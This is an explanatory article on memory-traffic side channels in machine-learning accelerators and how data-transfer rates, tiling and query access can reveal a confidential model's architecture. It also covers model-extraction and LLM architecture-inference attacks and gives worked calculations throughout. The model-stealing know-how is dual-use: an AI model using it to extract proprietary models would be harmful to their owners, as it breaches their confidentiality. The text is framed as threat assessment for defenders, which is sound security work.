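# Memory-traffic side channels in machine-learning accelerators: how data-transfer rates reveal a confidential model architecture

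## What an accelerator transfers and what an observer can learn

A memory-traffic side channel leaks information through the amount and timing of the data that a chip exchanges with its memory. Here the chip is an accelerator, a processor that runs neural networks, either a graphics processor (GPU) or a more specialised neural processing unit (NPU). A neural network is a sequence of layers. Some layers multiply their input by a table of trained numbers, called weights, while others do something simpler, such as taking the largest of a few values. While the network runs, the accelerator must keep fetching weights from memory, in amounts and at times that depend on the layers. Someone who can measure these transfers may therefore be able to work out the network's design without reading any of the data. Encrypting the memory does not prevent this by itself, because encrypted data takes up about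 as many bytes as unencrypted data.

The problem arises mainly when the owner of a confidential model runs it on hardware that someone else controls or shares, such as a rented accelerator in a cloud data centre, or ships it in a device that a stranger can open.

### One inference, from memory and back

An inference is one run of a trained network on one input. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is a convenient chip on which to follow an inference because it has few parts and the main experiments on this side channel use it. Moreau, Chen and colleagues built this open-source design to work with the TVM compiler and described it in *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (2018).

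The weights and the input start in DRAM, the main memory outside the compute units. VTA's fetch module reads instructions from DRAM and sends each one to the module that executes it. The load module then copies a piece of the input and a piece of the weights into small on-chip memories by direct memory access (DMA), in which a transfer engine moves whole blocks without a processor copying them word by word. The compute module multiplies the two pieces and adds up the products or, for the simpler layers, takes maxima or sums. The store module writes the results back to DRAM, and the next layer loads them from there. *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (2026) describes the same chip's on-chip memory as three buffers, for inputs, weights and accumulated results.

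The modules work at the same time. While the compute module processes one piece, the load module can fetch the next, but it has to wait when no buffer is free. Traffic to DRAM therefore tends to come in bursts.

Much larger chips move data along the same path. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) keep weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast form of DRAM next to the processor. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a TPU multiplies two matrices. It copies chunks of both from HBM into a small on-chip memory, multiplies them, and copies the result back chunk by chunk, overlapping the copying with the arithmetic.

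If all the weights could stay on the chip, most of this traffic would disappear after the first inference, but they rarely fit. The VTA prototype in *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020), which runs on a small development board, has 2 MB of on-chip memory for weights. A convolution is a layer that slides small filters across an image, which is made up of parallel grids of values called channels, like the red, green and blue of a photograph. A convolution with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 512 × 512 × 9, or 2.36 million, weights. At one byte each, the weights of this single layer exceed the prototype's on-chip memory.

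Larger chips have larger buffers, but they also run larger models. *TPU Deep Dive* (henryhmko, 2025) lists 32 GiB of HBM for the fourth-generation TPU, compared with 128 MiB of shared on-chip memory and another 32 MiB in each of its two cores. *How To Scale Your Model* describes a language model with 200 billion two-byte weights spread over 32 such chips. Each chip holds 12.5 GB of weights, about 60 times the combined capacity of its on-chip memories. The model must load all of its weights from HBM at every sampling step, which takes about 10 milliseconds, so an observer of that memory interface can see the whole network's weight traffic about 100 times a second.

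To work within the accelerator's limited internal memory, the compiler divides each layer's data into tiles, blocks small enough for the chip to load in one go. It chooses the tiles separately for each layer. The compiler TVM, for example, automatically searches for the division that makes each layer run fastest. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) explains that the best choice depends on the number of filters, the layer's height, width and channels, and how much of the input and partial sums the chip can reuse. The size and number of tiles therefore carry information about the layer. In *SESAME*, a plot of read traffic for the fifth layer of the image classifier VGG16 shows the layer's 32 tiles as separate bursts.

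The layers also differ in how many weights they need for a given amount of arithmetic. The convolution above, working on an image of 28 × 28 points, takes 1.85 billion multiplications, as does a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels working on 224 × 224 points. The first has 2.36 million weights and the second about 37,000. If arithmetic limits the speed and every weight crosses the memory bus once, the chip spends equally long on both layers but loads weights 64 times as fast for the first. A pooling layer, which shrinks an image by keeping one value from each small patch, has no weights. Sometimes memory limits the speed instead, and Moreau and colleagues give convolutions with a 1 × 1 filter as an example.

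Prefetching weakens this correspondence between layers and traffic. How To Scale Your Model describes it as loading the weights of a later layer while the chip is still computing an earlier one. The traffic at that moment comes partly from each layer, so a change in traffic no longer coincides with a change of layer.

### The design, the weights and the user's data

An accelerator handles a model's architecture, its weights and user data, any of which somebody might want to keep secret. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classifies attacks by which of these they target. The architecture is the number, order, type and dimensions of the layers; *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) also includes the connections between them. The weights are the values learned in training.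 User data is whatever a customer submits, such as a medical scan.

Memory traffic mainly reveals a model's architecture. *SESAME* lists observation of memory bandwidth on a shared accelerator as a threat to a private model but not to a private input. This is because the compiler fixes the tiles before any input arrives, so pictures of a cat and a lorry cause the same loads in the same order. The number of bytes in a weight tile also does not depend on the values of the weights.

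On chips that compress data or skip zeros, the volume of data transferred also depends on the values. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) describes an attack called HuffDuff that exploits this. The attacker submits inputs that are all zeros except for a single 1, and infers the filter sizes from the volume of non-zero values the chip then transfers. Anyone assessing such a chip cannot assume that its traffic reveals only the architecture.

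In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a secret without reading it directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its glossary entry *side channel*, describes inferring a secret from non-functional characteristics of a program, such as its execution time or memory, or from indirect effects of the hardware, such as power consumption. For example, an attacker who counts how many bytes left a DRAM chip in the last few microseconds is using a side channel. Copying weights out of an unprotected chip is direct reading, which encryption stops.

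Published attacks on architectures differ in what they achieve. Some identify the running model, which means picking it from a list of models that the observer profiled beforehand. In *Memory DisOrder* (2026), for example, the attacking program detects changes in the order in which memory operations take effect and uses them to tell which of five common architectures is running in another process. *NVBleed* (2025) uses a classifier to distinguish several applications, including small neural networks, by the delays they cause on the links between Nvidia GPUs. When the attacker can also read the GPU's performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as bytes transferred, the best F1 scores (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) exceed 92% on one machine and 97% on another.

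Reconstruction means deriving the layers of a model that is not on any list of candidates. Hu and colleagues attempt this on a GPU, assuming the attacker does not even know which family of networks is running. Reconstruction may leave several possible architectures. *Cache Telepathy* (2018), an attack on networks that run on ordinary processors, uses the processor's cache to observe how a program divides its matrix multiplications. For the VGG network, it reduces more than 10<sup>35</sup> possible architectures to 16.

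High accuracy at identification is weak evidence that an attack can reconstruct an architecture, because choosing among five candidates is easier than working out dozens of unknown dimensions. A company that has retrained a well-known public network without changing its layers is exposed to identification, since retraining changes neither the dimensions nor the resulting traffic. Reconstruction is the concern for a company that has designed its own network.

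### What an observer can measure

Shrivastava and Sarangi reduce the observations used in existing attacks to four quantities: volume, time, access count and write-to-read distance. Attacks that measure bandwidth add a fifth, the rate, which is volume per short window of time.

| Observable | What it measures | Does the observer need addresses? | What it suggests about a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
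| Volume | Bytes moved during the layer | No, but the observer must know when the layer starts and ends | Amount of input data and weights |
| Time | Duration of the layer | No, with the same proviso | Rough size of the layer |
| Rate | Bytes moved per short window | No | Changes of layer; size and number of tiles |
| Access count | How often the chip reads the same byte | Yes | Number of output channels |
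| Write-to-read distance | Bytes moved between a write to a location and the next read from it | Yes | Where one layer ends, and how large it is |

To measure the last two quantities, an observer must recognise when the chip uses a memory location again. This requires an address trace, which is a record of which locations the chip read or wrote, and when. A layer boundary, where one layer ends and the next begins, occurs when the chip starts to read back results that it has finished writing. Locations that the chip reads but never writes hold weights, so the observer can count the weights separately from the images. Each input value goes through many filters, and the number of times the chip reads it back is a clue to the number of filters. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that these relations form a system of equations, which an attacker can solve for the dimensions of every layer. They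 assume that the attacker sees encrypted data but unencrypted addresses.

A bandwidth trace contains no addresses, only a list of byte counts *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>3</sub> and so on, one for each window of length Δ. The rate in window *i* is *b*<sub>i</sub>/Δ. If a layer runs from window *m* to window *n*, its volume is the sum of the counts from *b*<sub>m</sub> to *b*<sub>n</sub>, and its time is (*n* − *m* + 1)Δ. Both calculations require knowing where the layer begins and ends. An observer with an address trace can find these boundaries from the first reuse of a result. Hu and colleagues get their timing from a second source, the PCIe link between processor and GPU, which shows when each small GPU program begins and finishes (a single convolution can turn into more than ten of them). An observer who has only the rate must find the boundaries from the rate.

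Even with the right boundaries, many different layers can have the same total traffic. A convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters and one with 1,536 input and 1,536 output channels and 1 × 1 filters both have 2,359,296 weights, so an observer cannot distinguish them by the volume of weight traffic. Their time or the pattern of bursts that their tiles produce might differ. This is why bandwidth attacks compare the shape of the trace with layers measured in advance instead of trying to solve equations.

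### The claim about bandwidth, and its origin

In the 2021 paper, Banerjee and colleagues claim that the transfer rate alone, without data or addresses, can reveal a network's layers, which would make this side channel more than a variant of address snooping. They write that the leak does not depend on the type of interface between the accelerator and weight storage (the memory from which the chip fetches weights, whether DRAM or a cache in front of it), and that it persists when the system encrypts both data and addresses. They also write that an observer can detect it through performance counters or through contention, the slowdown that one program suffers because another is using the same memory.

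Testing the claim means asking whether an observer can find the layer boundaries from a bandwidth trace alone, and whether, given those boundaries, the observer can identify each layer's type and dimensions. The second ability is of little use without the first. The paper's result also depends on the victim using the fastest tile sizes and the attacker having already profiled every possible combination of layer and tiling. The result therefore falls between identification and reconstruction, as the whole model may be new to the attacker but the attacker must have profiled its layers. The demonstration covers six image classifiers on a small prototype, which is much narrower than the claim.

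The idea grew out of attacks on address traces. In 2018 researchers reverse-engineered networks on an accelerator from its memory accesses, even though the data was encrypted. Mohammadi and colleagues cite this work as their example of memory leakage. In July 2020 Sarbartha Banerjee of the University of Texas at Austin, with colleagues there and at ARM Research, pointed out in *SESAME* that the obvious remedy, hiding the addresses as well, would not stop variations in bandwidth from revealing the layers. They described themselves as the first, to their knowledge, to observe this. *SESAME* mainly presented a design for a secure accelerator and used the attack to show why its defences were needed. The 2021 paper focused on the side channel itself. The earlier attack had used both read and write traffic, but the later one used only reads, on the grounds that the weights do not change during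 inference.

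## Deciding whether the architecture needs protecting

An architecture is worth protecting if someone who learns it can do harm that they otherwise could not. Banerjee and colleagues name two such harms. The attacker can train a copy of the model with similar accuracy, and can use the copy to find inputs that make the original fail. They cite earlier work for both attacks but do not test either. Other experiments suggest that knowing the architecture helps little with the first attack, and results for the second are mixed.

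### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy a model without a side channel by sending it inputs, recording its answers and training another network, called a substitute model, on the resulting pairs. The victim model's architecture matters only when the attacker chooses which kind of network to train. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of test inputs for which the two models give the same answer, even if it is wrong.

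Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tried several substitutes against the same victims. One victim was ResNet-34, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. After 45,000 queries, a substitute with the victim's architecture reached 93.50% fidelity, and the smaller ResNet-18 reached 93.40%. After 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 was ahead, 82.50% to 78.74%.

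ResNet-18 is closely related to ResNet-34, so these figures are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do after guessing the wrong family. SimpleNet, a smaller network of a different design, reached 91.41% after 45,000 queries but only 51.01% after 1,000. Part of that gap arises because the ResNet substitutes started from publicly available weights, while SimpleNet was trained from scratch.

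The attacker's data affected the substitute model's fidelity more than the choice between the two ResNets did. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-18 substitute reached 93.40% fidelity when the attacker used the victim's own training images, 89.64% with similar images from another collection, and 77.28% with artificially generated images.

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, limited the attacker to 5,000 queries and to images unrelated to the victim's training data. They compared ViT-L/16, a large public transformer, with a substitute that had the same architecture as the victim. Against victims from the ResNet family, ViT-L/16 did better in eight of twelve combinations of victim and dataset. On one dataset, it agreed with a ResNet-18 victim 46.23% of the time, compared with 25.27% for the matching substitute.

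Against a small transformer, ViT-S/16, the matching substitute did better on all three datasets, by 2 to 9 percentage points. But it also started from the same public weights as the victim. The benefit may therefore have come from knowing which public model the owner had used, which identification reveals, rather than from knowing the layer dimensions.

### Fooling the model

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network answer wrongly. An attacker who cannot see inside the victim model can construct the example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the victim. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) lists this transferability as one of the three usual measures of a stolen model, along with accuracy and fidelity.

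The best evidence that knowing the architecture helps here comes from Hu and colleagues. They attacked a ResNet18 classifier and counted an attempt as successful only if the victim gave the wrong answer they had chosen. They built each set of adversarial examples on four substitute models at once. Attacks using substitutes from other families succeeded in 14.6% to 25.5% of cases, compared with 43% for larger members of the ResNet family and 75.9% for substitutes with the architecture that Hu and colleagues had extracted. Identifying the family therefore gave part of the gain, but the larger part required reconstructing the architecture. They did this from a trace that included addresses, and a bandwidth trace might not yield as good a reconstruction.

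*NeuroUnlock* (2022) gives a less clear result. It describes an attack that recovers an architecture after the owner has disguised it, for example by adding layers. The victim was VGG-11, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Adversarial examples built with the recovered architecture succeeded in 51.7% of cases on average, compared with 0.3% for those built with the disguised one. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of recovering the architecture, because the disguised network failed to train and did no better than guessing.

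Public networks are a fairer baseline. In the same experiment, attacks using GoogleNet succeeded in 14% of cases, Inception-V3 in 48% and ResNet-34 in 88%. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim and happened to choose ResNet-34 would have succeeded more often than one who had recovered the architecture. Anyone able to query the victim could try all three and keep the best.

Different definitions of a successful attack may explain some of the disagreement, since forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing an error of any kind. The architecture therefore deserves more protection when a specific error would be dangerous, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

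### Attacks on the weights, and commercial knowledge

An attacker who knows the architecture also knows how many weights the model has and how they fit together. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes earlier work that assumed a known architecture and replicated a model's parameters by querying it with random noise.

More recent attacks still target very small networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports one on a handwritten-digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 units each. That network has about 14,000 weights, compared with 2.36 million in the single convolution in the previous section. The attack recovers at least 93% of what the paper counts as effective weights in each deeper layer, assuming the attacker has already extracted all the previous layers perfectly. The best previous attack failed beyond the third layer. The experiment does not measure how much harder the attack would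 be if the attacker did not know the architecture.

Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that, against their own defence, an attacker cannot check a guess layer by layer and has to train the whole candidate network to see how accurate it is. That is feasible for the 16 candidates that *Cache Telepathy* leaves for VGG, but not for the 10<sup>35</sup> it starts with. Shrivastava and Sarangi also expect a known architecture to help with membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) and with bit-flip attacks, which corrupt stored weights.

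The commercial value of knowing an architecture is harder to measure by experiment. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, note that most commercial providers of large language models (LLMs) do not publish their architectures. The number of layers, their width and the total number of parameters together determine what a model costs to run and how much memory it needs. A competitor could use these figures to estimate a provider's margins or imitate a design. None of the experiments above measures this commercial value, so the owner has to judge whether a competitor who knew the architecture would act differently.

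### Which owners have something to protect

Many owners have no secret architecture to protect because they fine-tune an openly available model, training it further on their own data. At most, they have kept secret which public model they used.

These owners may also have a more urgent problem, which is that an attacker could copy the model's behavior by querying it. Raj and Varma found that a ViT-L/16 substitute agreed with a victim based on the same public model in 94.28% of cases, compared with 73.20% for a victim based on ResNet-18. Such owners would probably gain more from limiting queries than from hiding memory traffic.

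Without its weights or training data, even an original architecture is only an untrained network, so it may be worth little to an attacker who has no suitable data. A competitor who has the data but not as good a design would gain much more from it. A company that spent months searching for a network that runs accurately on a cheap chip could lose its main advantage if such a competitor recovered the architecture. Protection is also reasonable for a safety-critical classifier whose architecture is unusual enough that an attacker has no close public substitute.

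The size of an LLM alone is not a good reason to leave it out of the assessment. Shrivastava and Sarangi regard smaller networks as the main targets of physical attacks on memory, because an LLM has so many possible architectures. But Ellis and colleagues describe most LLMs as stacks of similar blocks with the same width, so a few numbers may describe much of the network.

### What an attacker can learn without the memory bus

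Hiding the memory traffic helps only if the attacker cannot easily learn the architecture another way. The owner may have published it in documentation or shipped it in a readable model file. *Hermes Attack* lists other side channels that researchers have used, including the processor's cache, power consumption and response time. If the model is offered as a service, an attacker may be able to learn the architecture just by sending inputs through the application programming interface (API) and studying the answers.

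Ellis and colleagues demonstrate this with NightVision, an attack that estimates an LLM's hidden dimension (the length *d* of the list of numbers passed between layers), depth *L* (the number of layers) and parameter count. It uses only response times and the log-probability that the API reports for each token (piece of text) the model produces.

The log-probabilities reveal *d* because of how an LLM chooses a token. The model multiplies its last list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a fixed matrix *W* to obtain a score for every token in its vocabulary:

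*z* = *Wh*

Every list of scores is a combination of the same *d* columns of *W*, even if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. If an attacker collects the scores from many prompts in a table, at most *d* of its rows can be independent. Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a scaling and a constant for each prompt, which hardly affects this count.

Earlier attacks filled the table using an API feature that let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token. Providers have since removed or restricted that feature, so NightVision relies on the model producing each token by chance. It uses prompts that mix scripts, emoji and Braille to make many next tokens plausible. It repeats each prompt up to a million times and keeps the tokens that appear under all the prompts it retains. The number of independent rows in the table gives an estimate of *d*.

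For the depth, the attacker sends long prompts that require very short answers. If a prompt has *ℓ* tokens, the response time *T* is roughly

*T* = *βLℓ*<sup>2</sup>*d* + *α*

where the attacker finds *α* and *β* by timing open models. The way *T* grows with *ℓ* gives the product of *L* and *d*, and dividing by the estimate of *d* gives *L*. The parameter count then follows from a formula for a typical LLM, in which it grows roughly as *Ld*<sup>2</sup>. An error in *d* carries over to the other two. If the estimate of *d* is 20% too high, the depth comes out about 17% too low and the parameter count about 20% too high.

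Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters.

| Property | Signal | Average error, main result | Average error when the estimated *d* feeds the other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | Log-probabilities | 23% | About 40% |
| Depth | Response time and *d* | About 53%, given an accurate *d* | About 25% |
| Parameter count | Response time and *d* | About 53%, given an accurate *d* | About 65% |

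The two columns of errors cover different sets of models, so they are not directly comparable. The main results for depth and parameter count apply only to models with at least 3 billion parameters; for smaller models, errors often exceed 100%. The estimated hidden dimension was exactly right for four of the 32 models and within 10% for twelve.

The attack typically needs about 400 billion tokens per target, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The timing part needs only 10 million tokens, or $10, but by itself it gives only the product of depth and width. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, and they say that the timing method remains untested across varied serving environments.

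Ellis and colleagues describe an even less demanding way to estimate a model's size, a method by Li (2026) that asks the model obscure factual questions. Larger models can memorise more facts, so an attacker who has calibrated the score on open models can use it to estimate the parameter count. This method needs only the text of the answers, so withholding log-probabilities does not stop it.

Hiding a property on the memory bus gains little if an outsider can already estimate it well enough to cause the harm in question. A parameter count that is wrong by half may satisfy a competitor who wants a rough idea of running costs, but not someone who wants to rebuild the network. Unusual layer types and the dimensions of individual layers may still be worth hiding, because NightVision assumes a conventional design when it calculates the parameter count and would not reveal them.

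### Setting the target of the assessment

The owner can settle the scope in four steps before anyone measures traffic:

1. List the properties that should stay secret, such as the public model from which the network derives, its depth and width, the dimensions of individual layers and any unusual layer types. Next to each, write who would use it and what harm would follow.
2. Mark everything that is already public, including whatever follows from a published base model or a readable file in the product.
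3. Mark what an outsider could infer from the API, with the likely error and cost. Count a property as exposed only if the estimate is good enough for the harm in step 1.
4. Keep the unmarked properties as the target of the assessment.

A company that openly sells a fine-tuned ViT-L/16 may have no architectural details left to protect, and it can end the assessment there unless the chip compresses data or skips zeros. A provider with its own LLM design may not need to protect the model's approximate size, but may still need to protect the exact layer dimensions and any unusual layers.

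## Predicting the memory traffic of a model

Before measuring anything, a model's owner can calculate roughly what an observer of the memory traffic would see. The calculation requires the list of layers, the bytes per weight, the way the compiler divides each layer into tiles, and the speed of the chip's memory and arithmetic. It shows which layers should stand out in a bandwidth trace and which ones an observer would probably confuse with one another.

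### Bytes, tiles and time

Take a convolution with *K* output channels, *C* input channels and filters (also called kernels) that are *R* values high and *S* wide. At *b* bytes per weight,

weight bytes = *K* × *C* × *R* × *S* × *b*

VGG-16 is a convenient example because its layers are regular. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The second convolutional layer has 64 input and 64 output channels, so it has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights, which take up 36,864 bytes at 8 bits each. The master's thesis *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) gives 36,928 parameters for the same layer because it also counts the biases, which are constants added to each of the 64 output channels.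 The calculations below ignore biases.

The chip may load the same weights more than once, so the traffic can exceed the weight bytes. Banerjee, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *A Highly Configurable Hardware/Software Stack for DNN Inference Acceleration*, give a formula for the bytes that VTA loads from DRAM. (This is Suvadeep Banerjee of Intel, not Sarbartha Banerjee of the side-channel papers.) For weights, it simplifies to

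weight traffic = weight bytes × *n*

where *n* is the number of pieces into which the compiler divides the output image. The chip fetches all the weights again for each piece. If the compiler also divides the weights into *m* groups, the chip makes *m* × *n* separate loads, each containing 1/*m* of the weight bytes.

Dividing the output channels into groups increases the input traffic, because the chip reloads the input for each group. It does not increase the weight traffic, since each group has its own weights. The compiler has to balance the input and weight traffic while keeping the inputs, weights and partial sums within their on-chip buffers.

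Two limits then determine the shortest time a layer can take:

memory time = total bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = multiplications ÷ multiplications per second

If loading and computing overlap perfectly, the layer takes as long as the slower of the two. *SESAME* (Banerjee et al.) describes a prototype with a memory bandwidth of 400 MB/s and 256 multipliers running at 100 MHz, so it can do at most 25.6 billion multiplications a second. The table applies these figures to six VGG-16 layers, assuming 8-bit weights that each cross the bus once.

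| Layer | Input → output channels | Output image | Weight bytes | Time to load weights | Arithmetic time | Average weight rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 2 | 64 → 64 | 224 × 224 | 36,864 | 0.09 ms | 72 ms | 0.5 MB/s |
| Convolution 5 | 128 → 256 | 56 × 56 | 294,912 | 0.7 ms | 36 ms | 8 MB/s |
| Convolution 6 | 256 → 256 | 56 × 56 | 589,824 | 1.5 ms | 72 ms | 8 MB/s |
| Convolution 9 | 512 → 512 | 28 × 28 | 2,359,296 | 5.9 ms | 72 ms | 33 MB/s |
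| Convolution 11 | 512 → 512 | 14 × 14 | 2,359,296 | 5.9 ms | 18 ms | 131 MB/s |
| First fully connected | 25,088 → 4,096 | 1 × 1 | 102,760,448 | 257 ms | 4 ms | 400 MB/s |

Convolutions 5 and 6 have the same average rate although one has twice as many weights as the other. When arithmetic limits the speed, a layer with more channels has more weights to load but takes proportionally longer, so the number of channels cancels out:

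average weight rate = multiplications per second × *b* ÷ output positions per image piece

In this simple model, an observer can use the rate to learn about the size of the image, or of the pieces into which the compiler has cut it. To learn about the channels, the observer has to use the layer's duration or the individual bursts.

The bus also carries activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. Convolution 2 reads 64 × 224 × 224 = 3.2 million activations and writes the same number, so its reads and writes are each 87 times its number of weights. Convolution 11 reads only 100,352 activations. An observer who cannot separate weights from activations would see much heavier traffic in the early layers than the table shows.

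These durations are also minimums. Banerjee, Burns and colleagues found that one version of VTA used its matrix unit only once every four cycles. After they redesigned that unit and the one for simpler operations, the chip ran the image classifier ResNet-18 in about a fifth as many cycles.

The compiler can make an even larger difference. VTA's default tiling of convolutions uses little on-chip memory and reloads data often. Banerjee, Burns and colleagues searched for better tiles and cut the DRAM traffic of ResNet-18's convolutions by a factor of 20 to 400 on one configuration. A separate fix stopped the compiler from loading the same data into both halves of a buffer, which removed about half of the remaining input and weight traffic. A prediction therefore applies only to one combination of model, chip and compiler version, and it should use the tiles from the compiled program that the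 owner will deploy.

### The 32 tiles of the fifth layer

It is unclear which VGG-16 convolution corresponds to the fifth layer in the published trace, which has 32 bursts. The full trace has twelve layers, but VGG-16 has thirteen convolutions. Banerjee, Burns and colleagues mention that VTA leaves the first convolution to the ordinary processor by default because it has only three input channels. If that happened here, the fifth traced layer is convolution 6. However, Banerjee and colleagues write that a pooling layer separates layers 2 and 3, which is true only if layer 1 is the first convolution.

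If the chip loaded each weight once, every burst carried 294,912 ÷ 32 = 9,216 bytes for convolution 5, or 18,432 bytes for convolution 6. But the number of bursts does not show whether it did. For convolution 6, all of the following give 32:

| Weight groups (*m*) | Image pieces (*n*) | Bytes per burst | Total weight traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 18,432 | 0.59 MB |
| 8 | 4 | 73,728 | 2.36 MB |
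| 1 | 32 | 589,824 | 18.9 MB |

With eight weight groups and four image pieces, the layer moves exactly as many weight bytes as convolution 9 would if it loaded its weights once. An observer needs to count the bursts, measure their size, and know how this compiler tends to divide layers.

The buffer sizes rule out some ways of dividing a layer into tiles. Both candidates for the fifth layer produce 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 results, and VTA can use up to four bytes for each partial sum, or 3.2 MB in total. *SESAME* lists 512 KB of on-chip memory for partial sums, so at four bytes each the chip would have to compute the results in at least seven parts. An owner can do the same check on inputs and weights to quickly find a lower limit on the number of tiles.

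### Where one layer meets the next

Banerjee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of neighbouring layers, which differ in how visible the boundary between them is.

**Different tile sizes.** The bursts themselves change at the boundary. This is more likely due to the smaller image after pooling, often with more channels, than to a change of filter size, because every filter in VGG-16 is 3 × 3. The 2021 paper attributes it to a change of filter size with a pooling layer in between. Between convolutions 4 and 5, for example, the image shrinks from 112 × 112 to 56 × 56. If the compiler divides neither image, the average weight rate rises from 2 to 8 MB/s.

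If the compiler uses tiles of 18,432 bytes for both convolutions 5 and 6, the first loads 16 tiles and the second loads 32. With the same image size, the bursts also arrive at the same average rate, so the observer sees 48 similar bursts with no change in height after the sixteenth. Knowing how long a 16-tile layer takes on this chip would help the observer locate the boundary between the two layers.

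Convolutions 6 and 7 are identical layers, each with 256 input and 256 output channels and working on 56 × 56 images, so together they produce 64 similar bursts. A single convolution from 256 to 512 channels at the same image size would have as many weights as the pair and take as many multiplications, so an observer could not distinguish the two designs from weight traffic and arithmetic time.

The activation traffic might distinguish two layers from one. If each layer loads its input once, two layers read 1.6 MB of activations and a single layer reads 0.8 MB. Loading may also pause between two layers, since the second cannot use results that the first has not finished. In a timeline of ResNet-18 on VTA, Banerjee, Burns and colleagues show one layer that loads, computes and stores in sequence, leaving such a pause. The layer before it overlaps these steps, probably because it uses double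 buffering, in which the chip fills one half of a buffer while computing from the other. This overlap is meant to save time, but it can also make the boundary between layers harder to see.

### Different layers with the same weight traffic

An observer cannot use weight traffic to distinguish a convolution with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels from one with 1 × 1 filters, 192 input channels and 192 output channels, because both have 36,864 weights. The same problem arises with the 512-channel and 1,536-channel convolutions described earlier.

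Duration seems an obvious way to separate them, but it often fails. Each weight takes part in one multiplication per output position, so on images of the same size the two layers need exactly the same number of multiplications. For a 56 × 56 image at 8 bits, the comparison looks like this:

| | 3 × 3 filters, 64 channels | 1 × 1 filters, 192 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight bytes | 36,864 | 36,864 |
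| Activations read and written | 401,408 bytes | 1,204,224 bytes |
| Multiplications | 116 million | 116 million |
| Memory time at 400 MB/s | 1.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Arithmetic time at 25.6 billion per second | 4.5 ms | 4.5 ms |

On a chip with these speeds, arithmetic limits both layers, so they should take equally long. With four times as many multipliers and the same memory, each layer's arithmetic would take 1.1 ms. The 1 × 1 layer would then be limited by the transfer of its activations and would take almost three times as long as the other layer.

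The activation traffic differs by a factor of three on both chips, so it is the more reliable signal if the observer can see it. The filter size also affects traffic, but less. If the compiler cuts the image into horizontal strips, a 3 × 3 filter needs a row from each neighbouring strip, so a strip in the middle of the image needs 16 rows of input to produce 14 rows of output. A 1 × 1 filter needs only 14 rows of input.

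More detailed counts can remove most of the doubt. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) combines weight reads, output writes and cycle counts to recover the five convolutions of the image classifier AlexNet. In the first of these layers, the accelerator writes 290,400 outputs, which equals 96 channels of 55 × 55 positions. The attack also uses an event at cycle 363, which equals the number of weights in one filter (11 × 11 × 3). A bandwidth trace with windows thousands of cycles long would not show this event. The number of weight reads, 2,927,232, is not the size of the layer, because the accelerator reads each of the layer's 34,848 weights 84 times.

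### A transformer generating text

Most large language models are transformers. Each of their blocks has an attention part, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. If the hidden dimension is *d*, the attention part of a standard block has four matrices of *d* × *d* weights. The feed-forward part has two matrices of *d* × 4*d* weights, so the block has 12*d*<sup>2</sup> weights in total.

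With *d* = 4,096 and two bytes per weight, a block takes up 12 × 4,096<sup>2</sup> × 2 bytes, or about 403 MB. An accelerator that reads 2 TB/s loads it in 0.2 ms. Loading 32 blocks means reading 12.9 GB, which takes about 6.4 ms. The chip has to repeat this read for every token it generates, because each token depends on the one before.

For a single user, the arithmetic takes much less time than loading the weights, since each weight is used in only one multiplication per token. The chip therefore reads from memory at close to full speed almost all the time. Unlike in VGG-16, the rate would be nearly flat, and an observer would have to look for brief dips between matrices. Within a block, each attention matrix would take about 17 microseconds to load and each feed-forward matrix about 67, with a dip after each one.

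The same pattern of short and long stretches repeats 32 times because all the blocks have the same dimensions. The repetition is then interrupted by the matrix that turns the last list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this matrix takes up 0.8 GB and loads in 0.4 ms, twice as long as a block. An observer who can see the dips could count the repetitions between two such interruptions to get the depth, and calculate *d* from the length of one repetition. Identical neighbours are easier to tell apart here than in VGG-16 because each block has a recognisable internal pattern.

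When the chip processes the prompt, by contrast, it works on all the tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after loading it. If the chip can do 250 trillion multiplications a second, a 2,000-token prompt takes at least 1.6 ms per block. During that time the chip loads the same 0.4 GB, at an average of 250 GB/s.

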